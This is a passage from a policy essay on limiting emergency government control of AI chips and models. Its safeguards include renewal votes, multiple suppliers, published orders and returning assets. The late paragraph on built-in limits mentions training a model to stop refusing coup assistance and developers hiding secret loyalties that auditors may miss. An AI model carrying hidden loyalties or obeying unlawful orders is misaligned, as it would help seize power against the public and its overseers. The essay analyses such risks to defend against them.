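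Legislative renewal is a stronger check if the power ends unless legislators vote to keep it. Under the National Emergencies Act, legislators who want to end an emergency must instead vote to end it. Congress did so in 2019 for the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. H.R. 7688 would set a time limit for Defense Production Act controls on the civilian market, but it would not cover ordinary priority orders.

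Legislators also tend to approve emergency powers during a crisis. Britain's Coronavirus Act required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. In September 2020, the Commons renewed them by 330 votes to 24. Most of the powers still expired in March 2022, under the two-year limit originally set in the act. A good rule for AI might require a vote every few months and set a final date that only a new law could change.

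Both safeguards work better for chips than for models. When an order expires, the cloud company can rent its chips to someone else. But an expiry date does not undo what officials learned from a secret model, or remove an AI system that has already taken over an agency's work. Time limits would also not stop a company from gaining too much power by itself.

### Keeping control divided

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for important systems from several independent suppliers. In the example of the twenty officials, suppose one model takes over fifteen jobs and is 90% likely to obey the unlawful order. Because all fifteen copies make the same choice, the chance that everyone obeys is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If the government splits the work among three different models and needs all three to obey, the chance falls to 0.9⁸, or 43%. This is still far above the original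 12%, so using several suppliers cannot replace human officials as a check.

Using several suppliers also limits the power of any one company, though it leaves more sites to protect from thieves.

Publishing emergency orders helps with both dangers. The Title 42 order was public, so lawyers and journalists could challenge it from the beginning. The administration still hasn't published its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models. In a pandemic, the government could publish the company's name, the amount of computing power, the purpose and the end date without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It could give secret details to congressional committees and GAO's auditors.

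An emergency order should itself limit how the government can use an AI model. Singapore's government promised to use data from its contact-tracing app only to trace infections, then admitted in January 2021 that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament responded with a law that restricted police use of the data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime. It would have been better to put limits in law from the beginning. An order could restrict an AI model to named laboratories and medical work, and an independent body could keep the records of what officials asked the model to do.

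Some limits can also be built into the model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help anyone with a coup, including a president or a chief executive, and they want independent auditors to check the systems for secret loyalties. But someone who controls the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing, and auditors cannot yet be sure of finding a loyalty that a skilled developer has hidden.

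The final safeguard is to return the assets. The government can easily hand back chips, and it can sell shares, as the Treasury did with its stake in General Motors. Model weights are much harder to return because nobody can prove that an agency has deleted every copy. It is safer for the developer to keep the weights, run the model for the government's scientists, and close the scientists' accounts when the order ends.
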